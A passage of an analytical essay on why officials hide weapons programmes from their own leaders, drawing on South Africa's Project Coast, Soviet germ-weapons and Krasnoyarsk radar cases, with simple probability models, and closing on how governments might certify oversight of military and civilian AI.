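South Africa began a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, in 1981. The government was elected, but the black majority could not vote at that time, so only the last part of the story took place under a fully democratic government. An army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran the programme through front companies. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, worked on biological agents intended to kill people. Gould and Folb (2002) reconstructed the history in *Project Coast* from interviews, documents and the evidence at Basson's trial.

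F.W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and tried to bring the armed forces' secret projects under civilian control. On 26 March 1990 the surgeon general, Niel Knobel, briefed him on Project Coast. According to Air University's *The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical…*, Knobel talked about gas masks and protective suits and also mentioned work on lethal chemicals, which de Klerk told him to stop. Knobel did not describe the programme's other offensive work or its use in assassinations. The catalogue entry for South African History Archive's *Documents submitted by Knobel (1)* lists a presentation to the president on the same date and gives its author as Basson, so de Klerk was relying on a text by someone whose activities he needed to know about. Knobel and Basson also assured him that the programme was defensive, so a committee he had set up to review secret projects left it alone.

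De Klerk learned more at the start of 1993. In November 1992 he had asked General Pierre Steyn to investigate the armed forces' covert activities, and Steyn used two intelligence services to check each other's information. Steyn's report described Project Coast as offensive. De Klerk ordered the work to end and the lethal and incapacitating agents to be destroyed. Basson had to leave the army at the end of March but remained a reservist.

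Basson himself arranged the destruction and reported that an aircraft had dropped the chemicals into the sea in January 1993. An intelligence officer certified this two months later, but accounts disagree about whether anyone had sampled the drums first. Gould and Folb found no record of anyone destroying the biological agents. De Klerk had been more careful with South Africa's nuclear weapons, appointing a professor as an independent auditor.

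By this time some concealment had ministerial approval. In January 1993, a week before South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, the defence minister, Eugene Louw, held a meeting where it was decided not to declare the country's work on CR, a powerful tear gas.

South Africa also had to file a Form F on its past biological work. The first one that Gould and Folb cite is dated 15 December 1993. Princeton Lyman, the American ambassador, thought it was not forthcoming about offensive uses or the risk that the secrets might spread. Air University dates the British and American objections to November 1993, so the two governments may have seen an earlier version. Peter Goosen, a South African foreign ministry official, said the country had lacked the technical expertise to write an acceptable report. This may have been partly true of the foreign ministry, but the people who knew the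 facts were still advising the government.

On 11 April 1994, about two weeks before the first election in which all South Africans could vote, Lyman and his British counterpart made a formal diplomatic appeal to de Klerk. They were especially worried about Basson, who had started visiting Libya. They asked de Klerk to brief their experts, destroy the programme's records, investigate abuses and inform Nelson Mandela, who was about to succeed him. Some members of the American team wanted the culprits punished, but Lyman gave priority to stopping the secrets from spreading.

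De Klerk agreed to the briefings. At a second meeting on 22 April, he said that a defensive programme had been justified and that its records were a national asset which he would not destroy. He had read Steyn's report more than a year earlier, so he can hardly have believed that "defensive" was a full description. His officials had misled him about most of the programme in 1990, but by 1994 he was repeating their description of it.

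Basson briefed the British and American experts for three days. An undated document that Gould and Folb think he may have used includes a statement that South Africa would not develop biological weapons. This was misleading, because Roodeplaat had made some, though not the kind that armies usually have.

Mandela learned about the programme late. Five days before Mandela's inauguration, de Klerk had still not briefed him, and the Americans warned Mandela's deputy, Thabo Mbeki, that there was a serious matter to discuss. Mandela got a short briefing a few days later and a longer one after some months, for which Knobel said he and Basson were responsible. If they gave Mandela the same version they had given the foreigners, he may have believed that the programme was essentially defensive.

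The British and Americans returned in January 1995 to ask for a credible declaration. The new government's Form F described a "defensive biological research and development programme" that lasted from 1987 to 1992, though the government's own documents showed that the work had run from 1983 to 1994. The form did not mention Roodeplaat or any agents meant for killing people, and it referred to a biological threat in Angola for which Gould and Folb found no evidence. The government also rehired Basson as an army cardiologist because it could think of no other way to monitor him.

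The programme's technical records were on 13 optical disks in a safe that nobody could open without the president's key. The Mail & Guardian reported that Mandela had endorsed this arrangement after his briefing and could end it. An independent reading of the disks would have been an obvious way to check Form F. Keeping dangerous recipes locked up was sensible, but it also protected the officials who had filled in the form.

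### How the secrets came out

Democratic institutions did not prevent these cases, and their help in ending them was uneven. Congress helped most in the CIA's case. Its oversight committees did not know about the storeroom, but by 1975 Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies so aggressively that Colby had a strong reason to find their secrets before someone else did. The Senate hearings also put Helms's and Gordon's contradictory accounts on the public record within four months of the discovery. The Soviet government never held a comparable inquiry into its own programme.

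The FBI's deception lasted about a year and a half after Nixon's announcement, and ended because an official happened to attend the right briefing. South Korea's plutonium experiment stayed secret for 22 years, including more than a decade of elected government. Inspectors' samples exposed it, and neither the national assembly nor the press seems to have played a part. The laser experiments came out after four years, under pressure from a new international obligation.

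South Africa's judges and journalists did much more to expose the program. In May 1990, less than two months after de Klerk's reassuring briefing, the newspaper *Vrye Weekblad* reported that a covert military unit had used biological agents against Namibian guerrillas. Judge Richard Goldstone's discoveries about the security forces later pushed de Klerk into appointing Steyn. In January 1997 the police arrested Basson on drug charges and found trunks full of Project Coast papers that he was supposed to have destroyed. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid years, questioned the scientists in public in 1998. Basson's trial then produced much further evidence, although the judge acquitted him in April 2002.

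Even so, South Africa did not correct the declaration. It repeated the same account in its reports for every year from 1996 to 2000, though by then the scientists' testimony was public. Thabo Mbeki, who had held the presidential key to the safe since 1995, was president when South Africa submitted the last of these reports.

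## Why do officials keep the truth from their own leaders?

Fear can only be part of the explanation. The CIA official who kept the shellfish toxin had far less to fear than Saddam Hussein's commanders, but both left their leaders misinformed. Officials also protect their budgets and careers. Secrecy rules can hide the facts from the people who write the reports, and some leaders would rather not know. Sometimes the records have disappeared and nobody is lying. These causes often occur together, but they alter a report in different ways.

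### Fear

Frightened officials falsify bad news in their reports rather than leaving it out, as when Saddam was told that seventy broken-down vehicles were working again.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the general problem the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 2012), a chapter of a 1998 book, points out that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his people really worship him. The more he threatens them, the less they dare to say, so he has more reason to feel insecure as his power grows. Wintrobe was writing about popularity, but a general reporting on his own troops is in much the same position as a citizen asked for an opinion of the president.

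Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, model mathematically what a ruler can learn from signs of support. In the model, a popular ruler always sees such signs, while an unpopular ruler sees them with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. A ruler who initially believes he is popular with probability a should raise that probability to a / (a + (1 − a)q) after seeing support.

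The same formula applies to a leader who asks a ministry whether it has an illegal weapons programme. Suppose he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it has none. A denial should raise that to 87 per cent if guilty officials would deny the programme one time in ten, but only to 43 per cent if they would deny it nine times in ten, so in the second case he learns almost nothing by asking.

Gehlbach and his co-authors doubt Wintrobe's conclusion that repression makes a ruler less secure, because repression also makes revolts easier to crush. A very repressive ruler can send in the police without knowing whether anyone is plotting. This may keep him in power, but it does not help him with a weapons declaration, since the police would still have to tell him truthfully what they found in the storerooms. Gehlbach and his co-authors illustrate their theoretical argument with the fall of Nicolae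 Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator who looked shocked when a crowd jeered him in 1989 and was dead within four days, but they do not measure how much real dictators know.

Dictators also choose badly informed people to work for them. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule, surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. The ministries, committees and intelligence services that should inform them do not, and dictators often set them up to do the opposite. Egorov and Sonin had earlier explained the incompetence with a model of a dictator choosing a vizier, or chief minister. A clever vizier is more dangerous because he is better at judging which plots against his master would succeed, so an insecure dictator prefers a mediocre one. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called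 this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates.

Incompetence is a rough explanation, but it covers cases that fear does not. An incompetent official can send up a false report that he believes. The head of Iraq's declarations office, for example, misremembered how much enriched uranium his country had declared.

### Budgets and careers

An official who wants to keep his programme can usually put the work in a harmless category instead of inventing figures. Biopreparat's drafters, for example, described germ weapons research as defence. An official who wants more money may exaggerate, as Iraq's weapons industry did when it promised Saddam devices it could not build.

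In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that military organisations are groups of competing units, not simply tools of the people at the top. He says these units try to protect their power, size and autonomy, even when this harms the state. Sagan uses the United States as a hard test because it has a highly professional army under strong civilian control, and he argues that problems found there are likely to be worse elsewhere.

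Sagan's evidence concerns war and nuclear accidents, so it applies only indirectly to declarations. Waltz replies that nuclear war would be so terrible that any government will take care to avoid it, whatever its organisations are like. This may be a good answer about war, but not about declarations, because a false annual return does a government almost no harm until somebody finds out.

Better evidence of how officials falsify reports comes from Soviet factories and farms. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) examines managers who reported output that did not exist, using summaries of 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 party investigations from 1943 to 1962 in which the investigators thought the charge proven. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. Where the files give a figure, the fraud averaged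 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the investigations.

On 31 August 1943 the managers of a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that they had met the August plan, though they did not finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September, 44 per cent of that month's plan was still unfinished. The provincial party secretary found out and told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of the September plan, which it did not complete until 15 October. The minister for the tank industry then congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, which was probably how the fraud came out. If the minister had declared tank production to a foreign government that week, he would have unknowingly given the wrong number.

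The party secretary's involvement was typical. The managers' superiors in the party, local government and ministries made up about a fifth of the 454 people accused in the party investigations, because local bosses also looked good when the factories under them met their plans. Only 9 of the 163 defendants in the trials were such superiors.

Harrison's files contain only frauds that somebody reported, and the party's investigators probably picked the more serious ones, so the averages do not describe ordinary managers. The files do show that Soviet officials could falsify large quantities for months with help from the people who were supposed to supervise them.

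### Secrecy, deniability and lost papers

Compartmentation produces omissions. An honest official may compile a report in which every entry is accurate but a building is missing because he has never heard of it. This happens to some extent even without secrecy rules, because specialised departments lose sight of what the others are doing, which sociologists call "structural secrecy". Formal secrecy makes the problem much worse. It can also keep orders from reaching subordinates, as when the memorandum that extended Nixon's ban to every kind of toxin apparently never reached the CIA branch that held some.

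Officials sometimes keep details from a leader because he would rather not know them. He asks fewer questions, and his staff learn to keep the details one level below him or to pass them on aloud. The leader can then deny the matter without quite lying, and the officials can carry on. Yeltsin had reached this point by 1996, when he told Clinton not to bother him any more about germ weapons. Historians have trouble proving such arrangements because they leave little on paper, and the records may be just as sparse when a leader really was deceived.

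When records are lost or destroyed, officials have to leave gaps in a declaration or fill them with estimates. The people writing it may be honest, even if someone lied when the records disappeared. Iraq had this problem after its unrecorded destruction of weapons in 1991, whereas laboratory staff in Maryland had simply forgotten their smallpox vials. In both cases, foreign inspectors see a quantity that does not add up, which looks the same as deliberate concealment.

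### When does it pay to conceal?

Officials who hide things for fear or advantage are weighing up risks, and a simple condition captures the principal–agent problem they create for a leader. Let B be what the official gains by hiding something, such as a budget or a quiet life, and C what it would cost him to confess. Let p be the chance that the leader finds out, and F the penalty if he does. The official conceals when

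B + C > p × F

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, B is 2, C is 3 and the penalty F is 20, and that the official has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Hiding is worth 5 to him (B + C) and the expected penalty is 2, so he hides. If an angry leader doubled the penalty to 40, the expected penalty would be 4, and he would still hide.

Doubling the penalty may even increase concealment. A leader who has just executed somebody for lying is frightening to confess to, so C, the penalty for confessing, is likely to rise too. If C goes from 3 to 8, the official compares 10 for confessing with 4 for hiding, and has a stronger reason to hide than before. In general, harsher punishment increases concealment whenever it adds more to C than p, the chance of getting caught, times what it adds to F, the penalty for getting caught. When p is 10 per cent, every point added to C cancels ten points added to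 F. A leader who punishes confession as severely as discovery will hear nothing from an official who reasons this way, because a certain penalty now is worse than a chance of the same penalty later.

Confessing also gets harder with time, because an official who admits the truth after five years must admit to five years of false reports. Iraq's leaders faced the same problem with the Security Council.

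Harrison comes to a different conclusion about penalties because he assumes they fall only on fraud. In his simple model, a manager splits his resources between real production and deception, and a heavier penalty for fraud makes real production more attractive. A government that could penalize only fraud would be right to increase the penalty, but in practice Soviet managers also suffered for admitting that they had missed the plan.

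Soviet punishment was erratic as well. A secret decree of July 1946 set off 160 trials. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted up to January 1947 and sentenced four to death. By June the justice minister of the Russian republic was asking to stop reporting on the cases because there were hardly any new ones. In the party investigations, four out of five cases ended in reassignment or something milder. Most managers could therefore expect to get away with it, except in occasional years when the authorities made an example of some of them. Punishing people may also comfort the leaders who do it. Reason (1997), a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, observes that blaming the people closest to an accident eases managers' anxiety because they seem to be doing something, even if it does not make another accident less likely.

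The chance of discovery depends mostly on who does the checking. If a leader sends the suspect's colleagues, they have to find the problem and then be willing to report it. Suppose they would find it 60 per cent of the time but, because they share the blame, would report it only one time in ten. The leader would then have a 6 per cent chance of finding out. When Clinton raised the Russian germ programme, Yeltsin turned to the defence minister whose laboratories were under suspicion, so the chance of discovery could hardly have been lower.

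Soviet leaders knew that officials kept the truth from them. Stalin gave a few agencies, among them the statisticians, the police and the party's own investigators, the task of telling him the truth. But the investigators were lenient with people who were useful to the party. Leaders praised whistle-blowers and then failed to protect them, although insiders' complaints were one of the main ways frauds were discovered.

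Inspectors who answer to somebody else are much harder to influence. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) describes how, in the months before the invasion of Iraq, the American government badly wanted UN inspectors to report that Iraq had broken its obligations. Despite its power, the government could do very little to change what they wrote, because they answered to the Security Council as a whole. Critics called the inspectors incompetent or biased. A leader who wants to know what his own arms industry is doing needs inspectors who are just as independent of that industry, even if it finds them frustrating.

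### Forty offices

Even if nearly everyone is honest, a complete declaration is hard to achieve when many offices contribute to it. Suppose a government collects returns from 40 offices, about as many as Biopreparat had facilities, and a single omission makes the whole declaration false. If each office independently has a 98 per cent chance of reporting everything, the chance that all 40 do so is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent, so the declaration is more likely to be false than true. To be 95 per cent sure that it is true, the leader would need each office to be about 99.87 per cent reliable, leaving something out only once in about 780 returns.

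The number 0.98 is invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic because offices in the same government share a boss and a budget and tend to fear the same things. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each office reports fully with probability 0.999, but in one year out of ten the leadership has made honesty dangerous and the probability falls to 0.8. The average is still about 0.98, and the chance of a complete declaration rises to about 86 per cent because the omissions are concentrated in the dangerous years. But in a dangerous year, about eight of the 40 offices leave something out. Overall, the chance that eight or more offices leave something out at once is more than one in twenty, compared with about one in a million if the offices were independent.

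Shared incentives also weaken cross-checking. Suppose two offices know about the same laboratory, and it stays hidden only if both omit it. If they decide independently, this happens about once in 2,500 times, but in the example with good and bad years it happens about once in 250. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, makes a similar point about nuclear plants, arguing that extra guards can make a plant less secure. One fault may defeat several safeguards at once, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that the argument proves only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some might still bring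 a substantial benefit. Similarly, even with good and bad years, a second office reduces the chance of missing the laboratory from one in 50 to one in 250.

Harrison found signs of this kind of clustering. The party's cases came in three waves, around 1943, 1952 and 1960, which did not match any obvious change in the economy. He thinks managers watched one another to judge what they could get away with. The last wave included the Ryazan affair. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, promised an enormous increase in meat deliveries, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, publicly endorsed the promise. Other regions then made similar promises. Farms slaughtered their breeding stock and even their horses, and officials counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. One province could meet its target by buying its neighbours' meat, but they could not all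 do so at once. When the scheme collapsed, Larionov shot himself.

Provincial officials were not independent, so a leader in Khrushchev's position might have been wrongly reassured by the same good news from many provinces at once.

### Did the leaders want it?

A sceptic could object that this explains the details of cheating but not the decision to cheat, because states usually break arms agreements when their leaders want to. The biggest cases support the objection. Brezhnev's Central Committee approved the expansion of the germ programme, and Saddam approved the deception of the inspectors. Braut-Hegghammer likewise treats Iraq's principal–agent problems as worsening the leadership's own dilemma. Officials could not easily obtain the money and factories for a programme with tens of thousands of staff without approval from the top.

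Harrison's evidence also gives the sceptic some support. He suggests that Soviet leaders tolerated false reports partly because they would otherwise have had to admit that their plans had been impossible. Khrushchev had backed the meat campaign himself, so in a sense he had asked for the lies he was told about it.

The objection that leaders did know is weaker for smaller programmes and for later leaders. Nobody has found evidence that Nixon knew about the CIA's 11 grams of toxin, and South Korean ministers may well not have known about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. De Klerk inherited Project Coast, and his officers misled him about what it did. These cases don't show how often officials act alone, because the known cases include only secrets that came out.

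Leaders who order a secret programme make it easier for officials to deceive their successors. In 1992 Yeltsin's foreign ministry still faced the secrecy that Brezhnev's government had created.

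## Can outsiders tell a deceived leader from a lying one?

A leader who believes his officials and a leader who is covering up for them will give foreign governments the same denial. When Boris Yeltsin told Bill Clinton in 1994 that there was no illegal weapons work, he would have said much the same thing whether or not he believed it. Outsiders can learn more from how a government produced its denial and from what the leader did afterwards.

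- Who drafted the text. Biopreparat helped to write the Soviet denial of 1990, so the denial contained nothing that the government had found out for itself. This makes a text less reliable, but it reveals little about the leader, who may know that it is false and be glad somebody else wrote it.
- What the leader does with evidence. It is news to a deceived leader, whereas a liar learns only how much other people know. F.W. de Klerk had a general investigate the armed forces' covert work, whereas Yeltsin turned to the minister under suspicion.
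- Whether he dismisses anybody. A leader whose officials have tricked him has good reason to sack them. But a guilty leader may sacrifice a subordinate who only obeyed him, and a weak one may keep men he would like to be rid of.
- Whether access improves. A leader who wants to know the truth loses little by letting foreigners look. Refusals are harder to interpret, because governments hide embarrassments as well as crimes.
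- What the archives eventually show. This is usually the best evidence, but it comes too late for the diplomats. The Hoover Institution in California acquired Vitaly Katayev's papers in 2002, according to the Online Archive of California, a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

*The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a refused visit that hid only an embarrassment. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites, and illustrated the claim with a drawing of a test site at Sary Shagan. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that the visitors would quickly realise how old the equipment was. Velikhov took a group there in July 1989, and Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, found the equivalent of ordinary industrial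 lasers.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union broke a treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A Soviet minister later claimed that the country's leaders took years to learn the truth about it. Outsiders can check his claim against Soviet papers that have since become public.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, according to a clause quoted in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie's briefing for the American secretary of state. A large radar deep inside a country could help to guide interceptors. Because such radars take years to build, starting one would give a rival early notice that the country might be preparing a nationwide defence.

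In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a new radar at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk, to close a gap in its north-eastern coverage, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). But the site was far inland and the antenna faced across Soviet territory. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, explains the choice, drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts. A lawful site such as Norilsk, in the Arctic, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, and the General Staff chose Yeniseysk because of cost. Their cover story, that the radar was for tracking objects in space, was not entirely false.

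The CIA worked most of this out. In June 1986 its analysts correctly reported that the radar was meant to close the gap and that its builders had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. The agency did not declassify the report until 2000.

Gorbachev at first denied any violation. He did so in a July 1985 letter to an American scientists' group, four months after he took office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Urge U.S. to Affirm ABM Treaty*. He may have believed what he wrote. Ustinov was dead, and the officials who briefed Gorbachev already had the space-tracking story to give him.

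On 24 December 1986, Katayev (1986) wrote in a reference note for his superiors in the Central Committee's defence department that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna pointed inward. The party's central staff therefore knew the truth within 21 months of Gorbachev taking office, but the note does not prove that it had reached him.

Access improved suddenly in September 1987, when Velikhov took members of the US Congress and some journalists to the radar. They shot more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video without interference. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to admit a mistake without saying so. In October Gorbachev told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that construction would stop for a year.

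The most important Soviet paper is a memo sent to the Central Committee with a draft resolution on 21 November 1987. Six senior men signed it, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. In the National Security Archive's text, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, they never admit that the radar was illegal. They suggest several bargains, and as a last resort they would dismantle its equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. They dismiss "all other" American accusations as untrue, which suggests they could not say the same about this one. They also advise on what to leave out of the coming summit, so Gorbachev was presumably among the intended readers.

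By the summer of 1988 Soviet diplomats were conceding the point in private. On 24 August Viktor Karpov, in charge of arms control at the foreign ministry, had lunch with William Burns, the head of the American disarmament agency. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Karpov told Burns that Moscow recognised that the radar was in the wrong place. His admission makes sense only if the radar was for early warning, because the treaty did not restrict where a country put radars for tracking satellites.

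Three weeks later, in a letter to President Ronald Reagan dated 13 September, Gorbachev (1988) still wrote that the Soviet side had confirmed the radar was not for early warning. He said he was puzzled that the Americans kept complaining, and offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. He also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. The Americans replied that they were only modernising radars that had been there in 1972, and Gorbachev may have sincerely disagreed.

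The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when Shevardnadze met Shultz in Washington later that month, he asked Shultz to suppose that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, then argued that Soviet offers would settle the matter anyway. A minister who thought the radar was lawful could have made the same argument, but Shevardnadze's own negotiator had already conceded the point about its location.

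A year later, in September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet government would take the station down without conditions. Shevardnadze told James Baker, Shultz's successor, that it was an early-warning radar and that the builders had put it there because it was convenient and cheap. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an "open violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported him as saying that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station" and some time to learn "the whole truth".

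Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memo two years before. The claim may be fair for 1985 and perhaps for 1986, since the leaders had inherited both the radar and the cover story. But by November 1987 at the latest, Shevardnadze knew enough to propose terms for dismantling it. Bargaining took up the remaining two years. Karpov told Burns in September 1988 that the site had cost perhaps a billion roubles and that many people at home opposed dismantling it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988).

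Gorbachev himself was probably lying by September 1988, though this is less certain. His letter that month was false, and the men who signed the memo had no obvious reason to keep the truth from him while they proposed concessions that only he could approve. But none of these papers shows anyone telling him plainly what the radar was for.

The five signs were not equally useful here. Outsiders could learn nothing from dismissals because the men most responsible were dead. Improved access came two years before the admission and was a good sign that Gorbachev meant to settle. The lunches were the most useful for learning what the Soviet side knew.

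### What is a sincere denial worth?

Suppose that outsiders could somehow be certain that a leader was sincere. His denial would then be worth exactly as much as the answer his officials gave him, so the formula for a ministry's denial applies to it too. Say there is a 20 per cent chance of a violation before he speaks, and his officials would hide one with probability h. After he says "none", the chance that there is a violation is

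0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8)

If the officials hide violations 60 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.12 / 0.92, or about 13 per cent. If they hide them 10 per cent of the time, it is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2 per cent.

Usually outsiders are unsure about the leader as well. Suppose that an insincere leader says "none" whatever the truth is. The chance of a violation after the denial is then:

| Chance that the leader is sincere | Officials hide 60% of violations | Officials hide 10% of violations |
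|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% | 12% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

A leader who is certainly sincere but has bad officials (13 per cent) is worth about as much as one who has good officials and a 50 per cent chance of being sincere (12 per cent). Foreign governments probably spend too much effort judging the leader's character and too little finding out how his officials report to him.

Outsiders can use the same numbers to judge a leader who says, after a violation has come to light, that his officials deceived him. The excuse is more believable if his officials often hide violations. If outsiders gave him a 50 per cent chance of being sincere beforehand, the chance that he is telling the truth is 0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5), where h is the share of violations that officials hide. That is about 38 per cent when officials hide 60 per cent of violations and 9 per cent when they hide 10 per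 cent.

His later conduct should move the estimate further. If a deceived leader would order an independent inquiry half the time, and a liar one time in ten, then ordering one raises the chance that he was deceived from 38 per cent to 75 per cent, and not ordering one lowers it to 25 per cent. All of these probabilities are invented. An inquiry is also much weaker evidence if leaders know that it will impress foreigners, because a liar can then hold a feeble one.

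### Does sincerity excuse a breach?

A state is legally responsible for a false declaration whether its leader lied or was deceived. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by the United Nations' International Law Commission, a state answers for what its organs do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Nixon's order to destroy toxins would therefore have been no defence if the CIA had found its shellfish toxin after the Biological Weapons Convention's deadline for destroying it. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often cite them as a statement of customary law.

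The rule does not cover officials who act purely as private persons. An Iraqi who hid centrifuge designs in his garden to sell them later was arguably acting for himself. But Iraq had to hand over what the Security Council demanded, so that argument would hardly have helped its government.

A state in breach must stop and make good the injury. It may also have to acknowledge the breach or apologise, but under the articles this must not humiliate it. Diplomats had the same worry over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, reported a lunch with Yuri Roslyakov, a Soviet delegate, who called the radar a stupid mistake. Roslyakov said that the people responsible were dead, that Gorbachev was not to blame, and that the Americans could expect no solution that humiliated him.

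The law on ending treaties also ignores what a leader believed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend a treaty over a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to apply this term to the radar. Colin Powell's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Reagan a staff paper on the dispute. Those in favour said that doing so was the only honest course, and that if this breach did not qualify, future presidents could hardly act on less obvious ones. Those against pointed out that nobody had proposed a response, so declaring a material breach might look like weakness, or like a pretext for leaving the treaty. None of the arguments in the paper concerned what Gorbachev knew.

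### Protest, help or penalties

Whether a leader is lying or deceived matters for policy. A penalty gives a lying leader a reason to stop and a deceived leader a reason to investigate, but it may also weaken the one person with the authority to overrule the officials responsible. A private protest lets a deceived leader correct the problem without a public defeat, but it also lets a lying leader keep denying it without consequences.

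Soviet diplomats wanted to handle the radar dispute privately. Shevardnadze told Shultz that he would have preferred confidential talks and had gone public only because of the American accusations. Karpov asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if Moscow conceded. But Reagan had declared the radar a clear violation in 1984, both houses of Congress had voted overwhelmingly to support him, and the administration did not intend to sign any new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the violation.

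The British and Americans, by contrast, protested privately to Gorbachev about germ weapons, and some of the programme outlasted his government. The two cases differ too much to show that public pressure works better. The radar was 30 storeys high, so the Soviets could not hide it and outsiders could watch them demolish it. Gorbachev also had something to gain by admitting to it. Krasnoyarsk had been an argument for Reagan's missile shield, and the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that the admission removed that argument, as Shevardnadze no doubt intended.

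The Americans helped Gorbachev save face, up to a point. Shultz had no objection to the Soviet Union salvaging the equipment or using the site for something else. Nitze and Timbie wanted it to destroy the two antennas and the buildings that held them, but would consider letting it keep the power supply and other support structures. Ifft suggested agreeing on criteria to distinguish space-tracking radars from missile-defence radars, as a "small fig leaf" for Gorbachev that would also prevent another such dispute. But he insisted that the United States could not appear to give something in return for the Soviet Union correcting its own violation.

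### Leaders as allies

The best argument for treating a leader as a potential ally is that he can give orders that foreigners cannot. Karpov had warned Burns of a Kremlin faction strongly opposed to destroying the radar, and only the Soviet leadership could overrule it. Treating the leader this way also guards against exaggerated fears, because a government that assumes he is behind every violation may prepare for a plan that does not exist. About twenty senators told Reagan that the radar was probably meant to direct a missile defence, but Soviet planners had been saving money on an early-warning station.

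Foreign attention can also help insiders who want more openness. The Central Committee rejected Velikhov's first proposal, but his later tours gave foreigners direct evidence that neither government could easily dismiss.

Any leader can claim not to have known about a false declaration. If foreign governments go easier on leaders who were ignorant, leaders have a reason to stay ignorant, and their officials have a reason to help them. A friendly government may also wait too long to act, as the United States did when it accepted for years that Yeltsin was trying to end Russia's biological weapons programme.

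A leader who cooperates on one treaty may still lie about another. Shevardnadze told parliament in October 1989 that Soviet policy was to acknowledge mistakes rather than conceal them. In late May 1990, two weeks after the British and American ambassadors had protested about the germ programme, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported that the Soviet Union had just begun to take the radar down. That August, Shevardnadze assured Baker that there were no biological weapons.

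Agreements with a leader may not outlast him either. Gorbachev's generals resented the concessions he made in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Krepon suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the Russian General Staff later built a forbidden missile partly to recover what Gorbachev had given away, and that Vladimir Putin agreed.

It seems sensible to treat a leader as a possible ally while asking for something a deceived leader would gladly do and a lying one would resist. Taking down the radar was a good test because it was expensive and the Americans could see whether it had happened. Such a test is much harder to find for germ weapons. Yeltsin could ban the programme with a signature, but foreigners had no reliable way to check whether anyone had obeyed.

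## What would a government be certifying about its military AI?

Foreigners could watch the Soviet Union take down its radar at Krasnoyarsk, but governments have no comparable way to check a rival's military AI. Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for a person to approve each shot, and a software update could add or remove that requirement overnight. An inspector would need to examine the software, the records of its use and probably the way soldiers work with it, and few armed forces would show a rival any of these.

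Most international arrangements for AI leave the military out. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence, and the UN General Assembly limited the scientific panel on AI that it created in 2025 to non-military matters. If armed forces stay closed to inspectors, the obvious substitute is for each government to examine its own military AI and certify to other governments that it is under proper oversight.

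### Certifying a country instead of a company

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose certifying whole countries, though only for their civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would check whether each state makes the AI firms on its territory meet minimum standards, and would certify the state rather than the firms or their projects. National regulators would deal with the firms, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to take the firms' secrets. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The threat of losing markets would give governments a reason to police their own industries.

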